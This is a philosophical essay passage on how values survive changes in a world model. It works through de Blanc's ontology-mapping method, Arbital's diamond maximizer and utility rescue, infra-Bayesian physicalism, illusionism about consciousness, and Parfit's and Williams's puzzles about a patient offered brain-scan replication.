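Suppose the patient's old model has two states, "I exist tomorrow", valued at 1, and "I do not", valued at 0. After the clinic's offer, the new model has three states, in which she has no successor, one successor or two. For simplicity, the only action is to wait, which leaves every state unchanged. Each day the software calls her name and records either a reply or silence.

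There is a reply if the agent has one or two successors, and silence if it has none. The criterion then has a clear best solution, which matches one or two successors to "I exist tomorrow" and no successor to "I do not". Two successors therefore get a value of 1, the same as one.

Now suppose the software instead records each day whether exactly one living person matches her file. The answer is no with two successors, just as it is with none. The best map now sends "two successors" to "I do not", and the translated value is 0, although the patient's wish and the clinic's procedure are the same as before.

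In a third version the software calls her name again, but the recorder fails half the time when two people answer at once. Two successors then look like existence half the time and like non-existence the other half. Swapping existence and non-existence throughout any map gives a mirror image with the same score. A value of 0.5 for two successors fits worse than one that leans to one side, so the criterion has two equally good solutions, with values of about 0.79 and about 0.21. The starting point of the hill-climbing would determine which one the software adopted.

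| What the software records | No successor | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone answers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether exactly one person matches the file | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether anyone answers, with a recorder that often fails when two do | 0 | 1 | 0.79 or 0.21 |

A realistic old model would be far larger than these. It would include her body, her bank account, her marriage and thousands of other regularities, and a case with two successors would preserve some of them and break others. The fit would then be less sensitive to any one sensor, but the criterion would still weigh each regularity by how much it helps to predict states and readings. The patient might care a lot about whether only one person remembers her childhood and not at all about who can sign her cheques. Yet if the cheques had more effect on the software's predictions, they would also count for more in the value of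 two successors.

The method can't produce some answers, because every translated value is an average of old values. Having two successors therefore can't be worth more than 1 or less than 0. A patient might think that having two successors is twice as good as having one, or that it is worse than death, but she would have to add either view to her original wish herself.

De Blanc presented the method as a starting point. He called it ad hoc and said that it works only for one class of ontologies and becomes computationally intractable for large ones. He left open how to handle continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors are replaced. The last case would arise if the patient's successors had bodies or senses unlike hers. The method always produces a translation, though not necessarily a good one. It does so even for a value whose object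 turns out not to exist, and whether it should is a separate question. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved conditions under which a concept in one model is guaranteed to be a function of the concepts in another, but concepts that meet these conditions do not always exist.

De Blanc also suggested using a single large model and giving utilities to only some of its states, leaving the agent to generalise to the rest. The patient's position is much like this, because she has firm views on ordinary days and on death, and someone has to extend them to everything else.

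### Looking for diamond in an unknown universe

A person could read both models that De Blanc's agent used. *Ontology identification* is the wider problem of making an agent pursue the same external facts while its representation of the world changes, including when no one can read the representation. Arbital's diamond maximizer isolates this problem by giving the agent a precisely defined goal. In the simplest version Arbital describes, the agent runs on a computer with unlimited power that is separate from the world it acts on, and it doesn't have to account for other agents like itself. Ontology identification is then plausibly the main remaining difficulty.

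Carrying a goal over is hard because the programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and they may not know how the agent's model represents it. AIXI is an extreme case of the second problem. Its hypotheses are computer programs that predict its sensor readings. One of them might contain a perfect model of every atom in the world, but nobody knows a general rule for counting the diamonds in the world that an arbitrary program models.

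To get around this, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, a variant that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is represented as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. This works as long as the agent believes in such universes.

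Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. A person would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want the same diamonds. But the agent's utility function is defined only in terms of objects of type 6, not protons, and the programmers gave the agent no rule for replacing one description with the other.

AIXI-atomic cannot even adopt the new theory, because it can only consider universes of classical atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the evidence probably contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would believe it was looking at a simulation and would try to make diamond in the universe outside, though what it would do in practice is hard to predict. It would behave the same way if it could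 believe in universes made of quarks but gave them all the same value. In effect, it cares only about carbon that isn't made of anything smaller. Unlike Dai's robot, it doesn't crash, but keeps very competently pursuing something that almost certainly doesn't exist. Software whose goal referred to indivisible selves could go wrong in the same way.

The Arbital article calls the missing step *utility rebinding* and states that there were no candidate formulas for it. De Blanc's criterion is arguably one, but only for small models whose states someone has already listed, and AIXI's programs come with no such list. The problem could arise even without a revolution in physics. An agent might find a more efficient way to store what it already knows about diamonds, and the programmers would no longer know where the concept was represented.

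The article also suggests dividing the task in two. The first part is formal and consists of working out how an agent would get from "object of type 6" to "nucleus with six protons and six neutrons" if carbon-12 were the only isotope. The second is deciding about cases such as carbon-14, which the old description did not distinguish from other carbon. For the patient, the formal part would be to find her ordinary life in a description of neurons, and a method like de Blanc's might help with that. Deciding about the scan and the two successors belongs to the second part.

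### Ways of pointing at the right thing

Arbital considers several approaches, most of which begin by restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language that people can read. The agent might use models made of objects, causes and categories instead of arbitrary programs. Such a language could still express every computable pattern of sensor readings. The hope is that the simplest successful model would already include diamond as one of its categories, so that the programmers could look it up. But the agent might still use this language to describe a machine that simulates something else, as AIXI-atomic did.

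If the programmers could read the agent's model, they could search it for whatever fits a description. Carbon would be anything made of six of one kind of part, near six each of two other kinds, and diamond would be carbon bound to four other carbons in a tetrahedral arrangement. The agent could repeat the search whenever its model changed. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) develops a similar idea with the goal "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent learns a model of its environment, then looks for the part of the model that matches the specification. The specification is a prior assumption about the world, since the model may contain nothing that matches it. The patient has the opposite problem after a fission, because "the person who remembers giving this instruction" would match two people.

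Another approach is to identify diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But a picture has many causes, including the light, the stone and the geological pressure that formed the stone, and the agent needs a reason to choose the stone. Identifying the patient as the cause of the voice that answers to her name would be just as hard. Before the scan, her living brain and the pattern of connections in it both cause that voice, but afterwards only the pattern does.

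Whichever approach the programmers choose, some ambiguity is likely to remain. Arbital recommends that the agent then ask its programmers rather than optimise for a weighted mixture of the possible meanings. For example, an agent that found the middle of the corridor to be half "second square" should stop and ask. But the agent must be able to identify its programmers. If its goal describes them as made of carbon atoms, it may be unable to find them once it models the universe as quantum fields, and so unable to ask them.

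The article's last proposal is a map of the world with several levels. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when choosing an alloy, without modelling the wings atom by atom. A goal could refer to things at the higher level and stay the same while the lower levels changed, much as people still want diamonds when chemistry textbooks change. According to Arbital, nobody had yet proposed a formalism for probabilistic reasoning with such maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

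A reader who commented on the Arbital article doubted that the problem deserved this much attention. The reader argued that nobody would build a serious system by writing out a model of the world and defining diamond inside it, and that the toy example only makes that strategy tempting. In the reader's view, a system that had first learned what a programmer is could use the same mechanism to find out what a programmer is under a new physical theory. The reader agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem, but thought this a strange way to approach it. The objection is a good one for diamonds and programmers, since competent speakers agree about nearly every case. For "my consciousness persisting", it moves the difficulty to the learning stage, because the examples of ordinary survival all fit more than one rule.

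### Valuing computations instead of matter

Some of the later formal work goes back to histories of actions and sensor readings. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory of agents like AIXI by replacing the usual sum of rewards with any continuous utility function. It also questions the "mainstream" view that the agent has died when a predicted sequence of readings breaks off, and proposes an alternative reading in which the agent's model doesn't specify what comes next. So even when histories contain only actions and sensor readings, researchers have to choose what counts as the agent's ceasing to exist. Oesterheld (2016) instead started with a purely physical world that has no built-in division into agent and environment, and asked which objects in it have preferences and what their utility functions are.

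Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives a more direct answer to the ontological crisis. Infra-Bayesianism, as Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), is a theory for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. Such an agent works with sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst distribution in the set. In the physicalist version, different hypotheses may describe the physical world in entirely different terms, but they share the same mathematics, because running a given program produces the same result whatever the universe is made of. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach value to the computations the physical world carries out.

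Under their definition, the world runs a program, roughly, if the physical facts are compatible with only one result of running it. If someone works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, the display would have been different had the product been different, so the physical facts fix the answer. If nothing depended on the product, the world would not have computed it. The *bridge transform* is a mathematical operation that takes an agent's joint beliefs about mathematics and physics and determines which programs the world runs.

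A utility function over computations doesn't have to be translated when the agent's model of physics changes. For a diamond maximizer, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics originally used to define "diamond". For an agent that cares about its own experiences, the relevant computation is its source code, run on the history of what it has seen and done.

Kosoy and Appel considered giving every hypothesis a map from its physical states to an ontology of valuable things, but decided against it. Once a hypothesis includes the complicated instructions for recognising a paperclip, adding an absurd law takes few extra words. The law might say, for example, that a constant of nature doubles if all the paperclips are red. An agent that favours short hypotheses would then assign too much probability to such laws. De Blanc calculates his map from the two models instead of storing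 it in either, so this criticism applies less directly to his approach.

Kosoy and Appel define a selfish agent so that, when several copies of it exist, the best-off copy determines how well things have gone. If the patient has one successor whose life is worth 80, she loses nothing by having a second whose life is worth 10, and she gains if the second life is worth 90. Kosoy and Appel call this definition somewhat arbitrary, but they could not avoid a more general rule, the *monotonicity principle*, by which running more computations can never make things worse. The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but it can never rule out that the world runs others as well, since a closer look might reveal them. An agent that prepares for the worst therefore cannot express a preference against extra computations. For selfish agents, this means that extra copies never make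 things worse and that death is the worst possible outcome.

Kosoy and Appel thought this odd, because people can imagine worlds they would call worse than nothing. They suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that an agent may never be certain that death is really the end. They also considered accepting the consequences. According to a review added to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, the apparent conflict with human preferences is the strongest objection to the formalism, and every known solution requires accepting something strange.

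*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction by introducing a "conservative" bridge transform, which discards the possibilities in which the world runs more programs than the agent's beliefs require. An agent can then be confident that certain computations are not running, and can prefer that they not run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair but expected it to interfere with learning, because a more detailed description of the world would no longer reliably narrow down an agent's beliefs about what is being computed.

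With the conservative transform, a utility function can rank having two successors above having one, equal to having one, or below having none. The patient again has to supply the value of the second successor. She also has to say which program she is. Kosoy and Appel assume that an agent has access to its own source code, but the patient doesn't have access to hers. Since no scan would be exact, many slightly different programs could plausibly count as her.

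## What should become of a value whose object does not exist as imagined?

Suppose the patient has always believed she has an immaterial soul, and she meant "Keep me in existence" as an instruction to keep that soul in the world. Nothing in the software's model corresponds to a soul. The software could conclude that her instruction has no object and stop acting on it. It could instead protect whatever most resembles a soul, or whatever she was afraid of losing before anyone taught her about souls. De Blanc's measure of how well two models fit does not determine which course is right, because the choice is about what she should go on wanting.

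Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends *rescuing* a value by default, which means reattaching it to whatever its object turns out to consist of instead of dropping it. The name echoes "saving the phenomena", the rule that a new scientific theory must still account for the old observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre still had to explain why it appears to rise and set. Similarly, someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should still prefer it after learning what heat is. This is advice about how to react, and many people don't react that way.

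### Warmth and moving particles

The article describes a thought experiment in which people value warmth for its own sake. They want the world outside them to be warm, much as they want their friends to be happy and not merely seem so. Then physicists prove that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Picturing tiny billiard balls flying about gives nobody a warm feeling, so some people despair and conclude that the universe contains no warmth, only particles that trick our nerves.

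According to Arbital, the despair conflates the discovery that basic physics contains no heat with the value judgement that only heat found in basic physics would be worth wanting. No experiment supports that judgement. The mind's built-in picture of the world treats warmth as simple, and it would have been an extraordinary coincidence if that picture had matched the lowest level of physics, so anyone who insists on a match is bound to be disappointed. The article advises imagining warmth whenever one imagines jostling particles, which is no more self-deception than calling a certain arrangement of threads a sock.

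Heat is an easy case because anyone can follow how jostling particles would melt ice or pass their motion on to slower neighbours. The article admits that the identification may feel like an unexplained rule that warmth happens to accompany motion where the connection is harder to picture, but it holds that the same argument should still apply. This seems too quick for consciousness. In the story, physicists prove what heat is before anyone has to feel differently about it. Nobody has given the patient a comparable proof about her consciousness, so she doesn't yet know what to reattach her wish to.

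A reader of the article objected even to its treatment of heat, holding that warmth as people feel it is basic and that kinetic energy is only a model that scientists may revise. Someone who wonders whether a copy of her brain would feel anything can't ignore this objection, though someone choosing a radiator can.

### Three agents

Arbital compares three agents that might have to decide what to do about warmth. The first is confused, knows it, and wants to resolve the tension. The second has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't want them back. The third values disordered kinetic energy exactly as people used to value warmth. The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. Consistency therefore can't determine which of them the confused agent should become, just as it couldn't determine whether a copy of the patient would be her.

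The article admits this. It appeals to people who are still confused, arguing that it isn't very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. This argument is strongest when everything a person values is at stake. A patient who gave up only the wish for her own consciousness to persist would still care about her children, so her utility function would not be zero everywhere.

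The article suggests it may be lucky that humans can't edit their own code. Someone who decides that a rational person would feel nothing about warmth still has the old feelings, and may later abandon the decision. Software could carry out the decision, and once it had deleted the patient's wish, none of its remaining goals would give it a reason to restore the wish.

### One word for two things

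A *complex rescue* is needed when one word turns out to have covered two things. Suppose people valued the heat of fireplaces and the heat of chilli peppers as a single thing, "warmth", and then learned that chillies are no hotter than their surroundings. By default, the old value would carry over to both kinds of heat. But people might decide, given the difference, that they had never cared about chillies in the same way, and then it would no longer be obvious what the value should carry over to.

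The patient's "I persist" may need a complex rescue too, because the scan would preserve the continuity of her memory and character but not that of her brain. Suppose that she valued persisting at 100. At least three rules for passing on the value agree with everything she has ever said:

| Rule | An ordinary day | The scan | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either continuity is enough | 100 | 100 | 0 |
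| Each continuity counts for half | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| She needs both | 100 | 0 | 0 |

All three are rescues, since none of them throws her wish away. The advice to rescue it doesn't favour any of them.

### Dropping the theory and keeping the feeling

People sometimes build a false theory on top of a feeling. Physicists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and someone who believed this might have concluded that caloric was what made warmth good. After learning that the theory was false, she could stop valuing warmth, or she could look for the closest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Arbital recommends a third option, *rewind and rescue*, in which she drops the theory, goes back to the feeling she had before she adopted it, and attaches that feeling to what heat really is.

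The article's serious example is someone who believes that "good" means "commanded by God" and then stops believing in God. She could despair, obey the nearest thing to a god she can find, or return to the sense of right and wrong she had before the theory. Each course is again consistent, but according to the article, most confused people would probably find the last one most appealing.

Rewinding has limits. The article imagines aliens with an inborn sense that their Hive Queen knows everything. If they discover that she doesn't, they have no earlier feeling to return to and would have to extend the one they have, perhaps by obeying queens who know a lot. Some theories don't need rewinding. Alice, who believes in private property, worries when she learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the public atmosphere. Her belief never depended on a mistake about atoms, so she can apply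 it to a changing collection of them. A mistake in a belief's history also isn't always a reason to discard the belief. The article notes that Christian teaching about souls helped to produce the movement against slavery, and few people would want to return to the values that came before it.

The patient's belief in a soul could work like any of these. The closest thing to a soul might be her pattern of memory and character, which isn't tied to a particular piece of matter and could leave her body. Software that looked for the closest match would probably accept the scan. If it rewound her belief instead, it might arrive at a child's fear of falling asleep and never waking up, and it is much less clear that a copy's waking would address that fear. Rewinding assumes she learned about souls from somebody. If a belief in one indivisible self comes with the human mind, as Dai's account of the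 label SELF suggests, she is more like the aliens and has nothing earlier to go back to.

### Too few solutions or too many

Dai thought that nihilism deserved more serious consideration. He pointed out that nobody had a general solution to ontological crises, and asked why people should assume that one exists. Many people object to moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled translation of their values. But evolution built human world models as a patchwork, which may have no principled translation into physics. In that case no solution would be acceptable, and despair would be a legitimate response unless some other approach to moral philosophy worked, though he allowed that it might still be premature. Since evolution does not design with foresight, he wondered whether people could do much better than the coin-collecting robot that crashed.

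In response to the objection that people recover from losing their faith in God, Dai said that this loss is barely an ontological crisis. The person stops believing in gods but still believes in self, other people and dumb matter, so most of what they cared about is still there under its old name. One commenter described something closer to a rescue. He had been miserable for about two weeks after concluding that the universe has no meaning. Then he decided that he cared about things because his genes and brain had made him a creature that cares, and that this was enough. His case shows that a person can get through such a crisis, but he never had to decide what counts as himself.

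Another commenter thought the problem was too many possible translations rather than none, as Dai had feared. If the robot only has to go on collecting coins in the house it was built for, an enormous number of translations would work. More requirements would narrow the choice, but the commenter saw no reason why they should suddenly rule out every translation, unless someone insists that only one be possible. The examples in this discussion mostly support the commenter. De Blanc's criterion had two equally good answers when the recorder was faulty, and three rules in the table above fit the patient's whole life.

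Dai's argument therefore depends heavily on the aversion to arbitrariness, since someone who could accept an arbitrary choice would always have a solution. But the patient wanted the choice to follow from her own idea of survival. If she saw that her software had picked one of the table's three rules for no reason, she might not accept the result as what she had wanted, which would leave her close to Dai's empty set.

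### Not fundamental, or not real

A commenter on Dai's essay argued that anything real can be reduced to basic physics and logic, so a value attached to something real can always be restated in those terms, even if the thing isn't as imagined. The hard case is a value attached to something that isn't real, such as God.

Dai asked whether anyone had ever completed such a reduction, even for apples. Does an apple carved from marble count, or one in virtual reality? People usually say that it doesn't matter what we call it, but they can't say this about pain, because they care about pain. The commenter conceded that no concept relevant to human values has been completely reduced to physics, but pointed to partial reductions and saw no proof that completing them was impossible. So even if consciousness is real, the patient may have to wait a long time for the restatement.

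Whether consciousness is real in the sense meant by someone who wants hers to persist is a separate dispute. *No ghost in the machine*, an essay on the moral status of AI systems, describes a view that compares our current understanding of consciousness to how people understood temperature in the 1600s. Later science kept the concept of heat but rejected caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be, so the comparison leaves open whether consciousness as we now imagine it will be kept or rejected.

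### Illusionism

Philosophers use the term *phenomenal properties* for the felt qualities of experience, such as the way pain hurts or a ripe banana looks yellow. Thomas Nagel wrote that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. He thought this aspect of experience was accessible only from the creature's own point of view. *Illusionism* is the view that experience seems to have such private qualities but lacks them.

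In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) favors a version of illusionism in which a stimulus such as a burn sets off many changes in attention, expectation, motivation and emotion. Brain systems monitor these changes and build a much simplified model of them, which gives the person the impression of a single, simple quality. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared the result to the icons on a computer screen, which let people use the computer without seeing what goes on inside it. The impression is useful, and it tends to persist even in people convinced it is wrong.

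Frankish denies that illusionism does away with pain. If someone punches him on the nose, he enters a state that he dislikes very much. Illusionists and their opponents can both point to that state, and they disagree only about its nature. Hippocrates denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction without denying that people had seizures, and biologists who gave up the idea of a vital force still accepted that people were alive. Galen Strawson, another philosopher, disagrees with Frankish. He argues that Dennett uses the word "consciousness" in a way that excludes its actual meaning, and that if illusionists were right, nobody would ever have suffered.

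In Arbital's terms, Frankish proposes to rewind and rescue. He gives up private inner qualities, as physicists gave up caloric, and keeps the states that people dislike or enjoy, as physicists kept heat. Consciousness is a harder case than caloric because nobody is born believing in a fluid, but illusionists themselves say that the belief in private qualities comes from the way introspection works. The patient may never have had feelings about her experiences without also taking them to be private qualities. Frankish can answer that believing in illusionism doesn't make a punch on the nose any less unpleasant, so the dislike, at least, doesn't depend on the theory.

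Suppose that illusionism is true and the patient's wish is strictly for phenomenal consciousness to continue. Then the condition in her utility function is false in every possible future, even one in which she lives two more years of ordinary life. Every option scores zero, so her instruction gives the software no reason to prefer any treatment to letting her die. If the software instead reinterprets the wish so that it can be satisfied, it should preserve the functional states that she was calling her consciousness. A copy that functioned in the same way would also have those states. She could still object that a copy was not accurate enough, since Frankish allows that fine details of the brain may matter because of what they do. But she could no longer worry that a perfectly working copy would be a *zombie*, a being that functions exactly like her but has no inner experience, because the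 copy would lack nothing that she has now.

That would remove one reason for refusing the scan, but it wouldn't establish that the copy's experiences were the patient's. Illusionism is a theory about consciousness, and she also asked that the consciousness be hers and that it persist.

### Piotr and his zombie twin

François Kammerer, himself an illusionist, doubts that the value of consciousness survives illusionism so easily. *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* begins with the case of Piotr, who wakes every night for an hour in the worst pain imaginable, unable to move or speak. By morning he has forgotten it, and it leaves no trace in his behaviour. Almost everyone judges that the hour is bad because of how it feels. This supports what Kammerer calls *Phenomenal Value*: some ordinary phenomenal properties make situations good or bad in themselves, or would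 do so if they existed. An illusionist can agree, just as someone who doesn't believe in dragons can agree that they would be frightening. A stronger thesis adds that nothing besides phenomenal properties has value in itself.

| Position | What the illusionist accepts | Consequence | What is left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nihilist | The stronger thesis | Nothing in the world has value in itself | How to live with that |
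| Moderate | Phenomenal Value only | Pain is bad, but probably less bad than people thought | How far the revision goes |
| Conservative | Neither thesis | Pain may be as bad as people thought | Why Phenomenal Value seems so obvious |

In a second case, Piotr's zombie twin goes through the same hour with the same brain activity, the same judgement that everything is awful and the same desire for it to stop, but without phenomenal pain. According to illusionists, everyone in pain is in the twin's position. If the twin's hour were as bad as Piotr's, something other than phenomenal pain would have to supply exactly the same badness in every such case, which Kammerer calls an "amazing coincidence". For the moderate, it is therefore much more likely that real pain is less bad than it would be if it were phenomenal.

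Reducing the value of all conscious experience by the same proportion might change no decisions. Suppose someone values one more year of consciousness for herself at 100 and a year for a stranger at 80. If she accepts illusionism and halves both values, she still puts her own year first. Kammerer points out that this works only if everything she values is conscious experience. If she also values the survival of a forest at 60, she now ranks the forest above her own year, which has fallen to 50.

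Illusionists also have to explain why anyone should trust the judgement that pain is bad. People normally rely on introspection for this judgement, but illusionists say introspection systematically misdescribes our states. Kammerer thinks the most promising account is that pain is bad because it includes a frustrated desire for the pain to stop. But unconscious processes may also involve frustrated desires of a kind, so this account makes it harder to explain why conscious pain matters so much more than unconscious pain.

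Kammerer also finds it hard to explain the badness of pain by frustrated desire alone. He imagines Andrei, whose brain and behaviour match Piotr's but who feels only bliss. If frustrated desire made pain bad regardless of feeling, Andrei's hour should seem as bad as Piotr's, and to Kammerer it plainly doesn't.

Frankish replies that these cases don't test what they appear to test. He imagines Piotr's hour by remembering the worst pain he has had, making it worse, and adding the thought that it is a private quality. If illusionism is true, the pain he remembers was functional all along. He imagines the twin's hour by picturing a few items, such as a desire and a judgement, and this thin sketch of an enormously complex state naturally seems less bad. If he could imagine the twin's state in full, he would be imagining the same state he had imagined for Piotr, so it would be no coincidence that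 the two were equally bad. The same reply seems to work for Andrei, because anyone who pictures his bliss will draw on real bliss, including all the effects on thought and desire that he lacks in the story.

Frankish then considers the reverse case, a purely phenomenal pain with no tension, no racing heart, no wish for relief and no belief that one is in pain. He can't imagine such a state, and doesn't find it worse than having all those reactions without the private quality. This is a good reason to distrust the intuition about the twin, but only for someone who already takes illusionism seriously. A reader who is sure the private quality exists will think Frankish has described the twin accurately but left out what Piotr feels.

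The dispute has since spread beyond illusionism. In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argued that if the mind is entirely material, phenomenal consciousness is probably not especially significant for ethics. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, defended its significance against this argument and against a separate argument that consciousness can't carry so much moral weight because it has no sharp boundary. Kammerer (2024) replied to Dung in *Sentientism still under threat* and stood by the original argument. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain’t All That*, urged philosophers to take seriously the view that functional properties ground a creature's claim to moral concern, but allowed that phenomenal consciousness may be sufficient, though not necessary, for some moral value. According to Closer to Truth's *Kammerer’s Introspective Illusionism*, Kammerer doesn't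 think the consequences of illusionism are necessarily gloomy.

These arguments are about what is good, whereas the patient's instruction records what she wants. She could decide that consciousness has no special value and still want to be conscious, and her preference would be no less consistent. The arguments would bear on her wish only if she held it because consciousness had seemed obviously worth having when she looked inward.

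### Losing an unchanging self

The patient may also have pictured a self that stays the same while her thoughts and body change. Buddhist reductionists deny that such a self exists. They hold that a person is a stream of physical and mental events, and that "self" is a convenient name for the stream. A commenter on Dai's essay stressed that this rules out only an unchanging self, so most Buddhists don't have to conclude that they don't exist.

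Someone who followed Arbital's advice would transfer her concern to the stream and carry on much as before. Buddhist practitioners instead hope to lose the wish that their consciousness persist, because the discourse traditionally counted as the Buddha's first lists craving for continued existence among the causes of suffering. It also lists craving for non-existence, so losing the wish is different from despair. Commenters on Dai's essay disagreed about whether this helps. One reported, after about a week of meditation, that taking oneself for a single unified thing causes a great deal of unhappiness. Another, who had meditated a fair amount, had noticed no connection with suffering, and added that nobody is upset that a rock is also a temporary collection of atoms.

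The philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar view of persons by argument, and in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he described how it felt. Believing in a separate self had been like moving through a glass tunnel towards darkness, and when he stopped believing in that self, the walls disappeared. He still cared about the rest of his life, but less, and he cared more about other people. His death seemed less bad. The neuropsychologist Paul Broks, whom Frankish quotes, watched surgeons work inside open skulls, concluded that there was no one in there, and called this realization "a kind of liberation".

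Parfit's concern for himself weakened when his beliefs changed, and he was glad, though he had not set out to extinguish it as a Buddhist practitioner might. His relief is a problem for the claim that confused people will prefer to rescue their values, since he was once confused in the relevant way and was happy to let part of the value go. He also expected always to have doubts about his view at some level, which fits Arbital's remark that people can adopt a new ideal while keeping their old feelings. The patient wrote her instruction while she still believed in a soul. She might have withdrawn it after a change of mind like Parfit's, or she might have found the idea of a stream horrifying and held on to her two years. Her software can't find out by telling her there is no soul, because she is unconscious.

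## Is there always a fact about whether a person's consciousness continues?

Even if the patient had never believed in a soul, her software could not determine whether to accept the scan. Whether she would wake up as the copy may be a fact that no instrument can detect. Or there may be no such fact beyond the physical and psychological details.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a journey much like the clinic's procedure. A scanner on Earth destroys the traveller's brain and body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. The traveller seems to fall asleep in one cubicle and wake in another, and he makes the trip many times. Years later, a new scanner leaves him alive on Earth but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He talks by video link to his replica, who loves the same wife, intends to finish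 the same book and has forty years ahead of him. The machine on Mars did exactly the same thing as on the earlier trips, which were easy to think of as travelling. But now the man on Mars feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself, and it seems obvious that they are two people.

Some philosophers distrust such stories. W. V. Quine, whom Parfit quotes, thought they wrongly suggest that words have a logical force beyond what our past needs have given them. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, ask why a theory of the self that works across realistic life events isn't good enough. Parfit replied to Quine that the stories produce strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves, not our words. The patient has a more practical reason to take the stories seriously, because the clinic has made her an offer. If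 Quine was right, her word "me" may have no force in the one case where the software has to apply it.

### One procedure, two descriptions

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, showed how much our judgment about whether a person continues can depend on how the case is described. Two people, A and B, enter a machine that swaps the information in their brains. Afterwards, A's body has B's memories and character, and B's body has A's. Williams calls the two resulting people "the A-body-person" and "the B-body-person" to avoid prejudging who they are. Before the swap, A and B must each choose, on purely selfish grounds, which of these two people will receive $100,000 and which will be tortured.

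Suppose A asks for the money to go to the B-body-person, B asks for the opposite, and the experimenter does what B asked. The B-body-person remembers making A's choice and complains that he didn't get what he wanted. The A-body-person is pleased with the money and with his foresight. A and B seem to have exchanged bodies, and it seems that anyone facing the machine should identify with their memories rather than their body.

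Then Williams tells a different story. Someone who has you in his power announces that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten the announcement and everything else you now remember. You will instead have apparent memories that exactly fit another living person's past, because he will copy them from that person's brain. None of this is any comfort. People would dread waking from an accident in great pain and with no memory, and the prospect of also going mad only makes it worse.

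But this is what the machine does to A, described without mentioning what becomes of B. Williams looked for a point at which A's fear of the torture ought to stop, in a series of six cases:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. His character changes as well.
3. He also acquires false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. His new character and memories fit the life of B.
5. They do so because the experimenter copied them from B's brain, leaving B as he was.
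6. The experimenter also gives B the character and memories that A used to have.

A clearly has reason to fear the torture in case 1, and none of the next few changes seems to remove that reason. Cases 5 and 6 differ only in what happens to B, so A's body is treated the same way in both. Anyone who thinks A has moved into B's body by case 6 must therefore hold that A does not exist in case 5, and must find an earlier change at which he stopped existing.

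Williams thought an observer might be satisfied with the answer that some cases are simply borderline, but he could not see what A was supposed to do with it. If A knows that one person out of five will be hurt, he can fear that it will be him and hope that it won't, because it will either be him or not. If it is undecidable whether the person in pain will be A, it won't turn out either way, and fear is then, in Williams's words, "neither appropriate, nor inappropriate, nor appropriately equivocal". Settling the matter by convention seemed worse to him. Lawyers can decide who owns a piece of property that has gone through a confusing series of changes, but A can't stop being afraid just because someone has found a reason to call another man "A". Williams ended up unsure which option it would be wise to choose.

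This makes it harder to learn what the patient wants by asking her. Someone could describe the scan by asking, "Would you like us to move your mind to a durable new home?" or by saying, "We will destroy your brain and then start something that thinks it is you," without making a false statement about what the machine does.

### Replacing a person by degrees

Parfit compared two main accounts of what makes someone the same person over time. The *physical criterion* is the continued existence of enough of the brain. The *psychological criterion* is continuity of memory, character, intention and the like. A narrow version requires this continuity to have its normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain, so it would count the scan as death. Wider versions accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all, and would count the scan as survival.

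Psychological continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections. Suppose, to simplify, that two stages of a life are strongly connected if the later stage keeps at least half the memories of the earlier one, and that the patient loses a tenth of her remaining memories every year. Each year is strongly connected to the next, but after seven years she has only 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, of the memories she started with, so the first and last stages are not strongly connected. Identity has to carry over from link to link, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Parfit therefore counts a person as continuing as long as each link in the chain is strong, even if the two ends have little in common.

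Joseph Butler objected in the eighteenth century that defining identity by memory is circular. A person can remember only her own experiences, so memory presupposes the identity it should explain. Parfit replaced memory with *quasi-memory*. A person quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, someone did have it, and her apparent memory depends on it in the right causal way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane then seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice, where she has never been, so she quasi-remembers Paul's experience. Software that had to find the patient's successor could look for quasi-memories of the patient's experiences without first deciding whether the person who has them is the patient.

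Both criteria are *reductionist*, meaning that under them a person's continued existence consists in more particular facts. Parfit illustrates what follows with a club that stops meeting. Some years later, a few of its members start holding meetings under the same name and rules. Neither the rules nor the law determines whether this is the old club revived or a new one just like it. Someone who knew everything about the members and their meetings would not be missing a fact. The question is *empty* because the two answers describe the same events.

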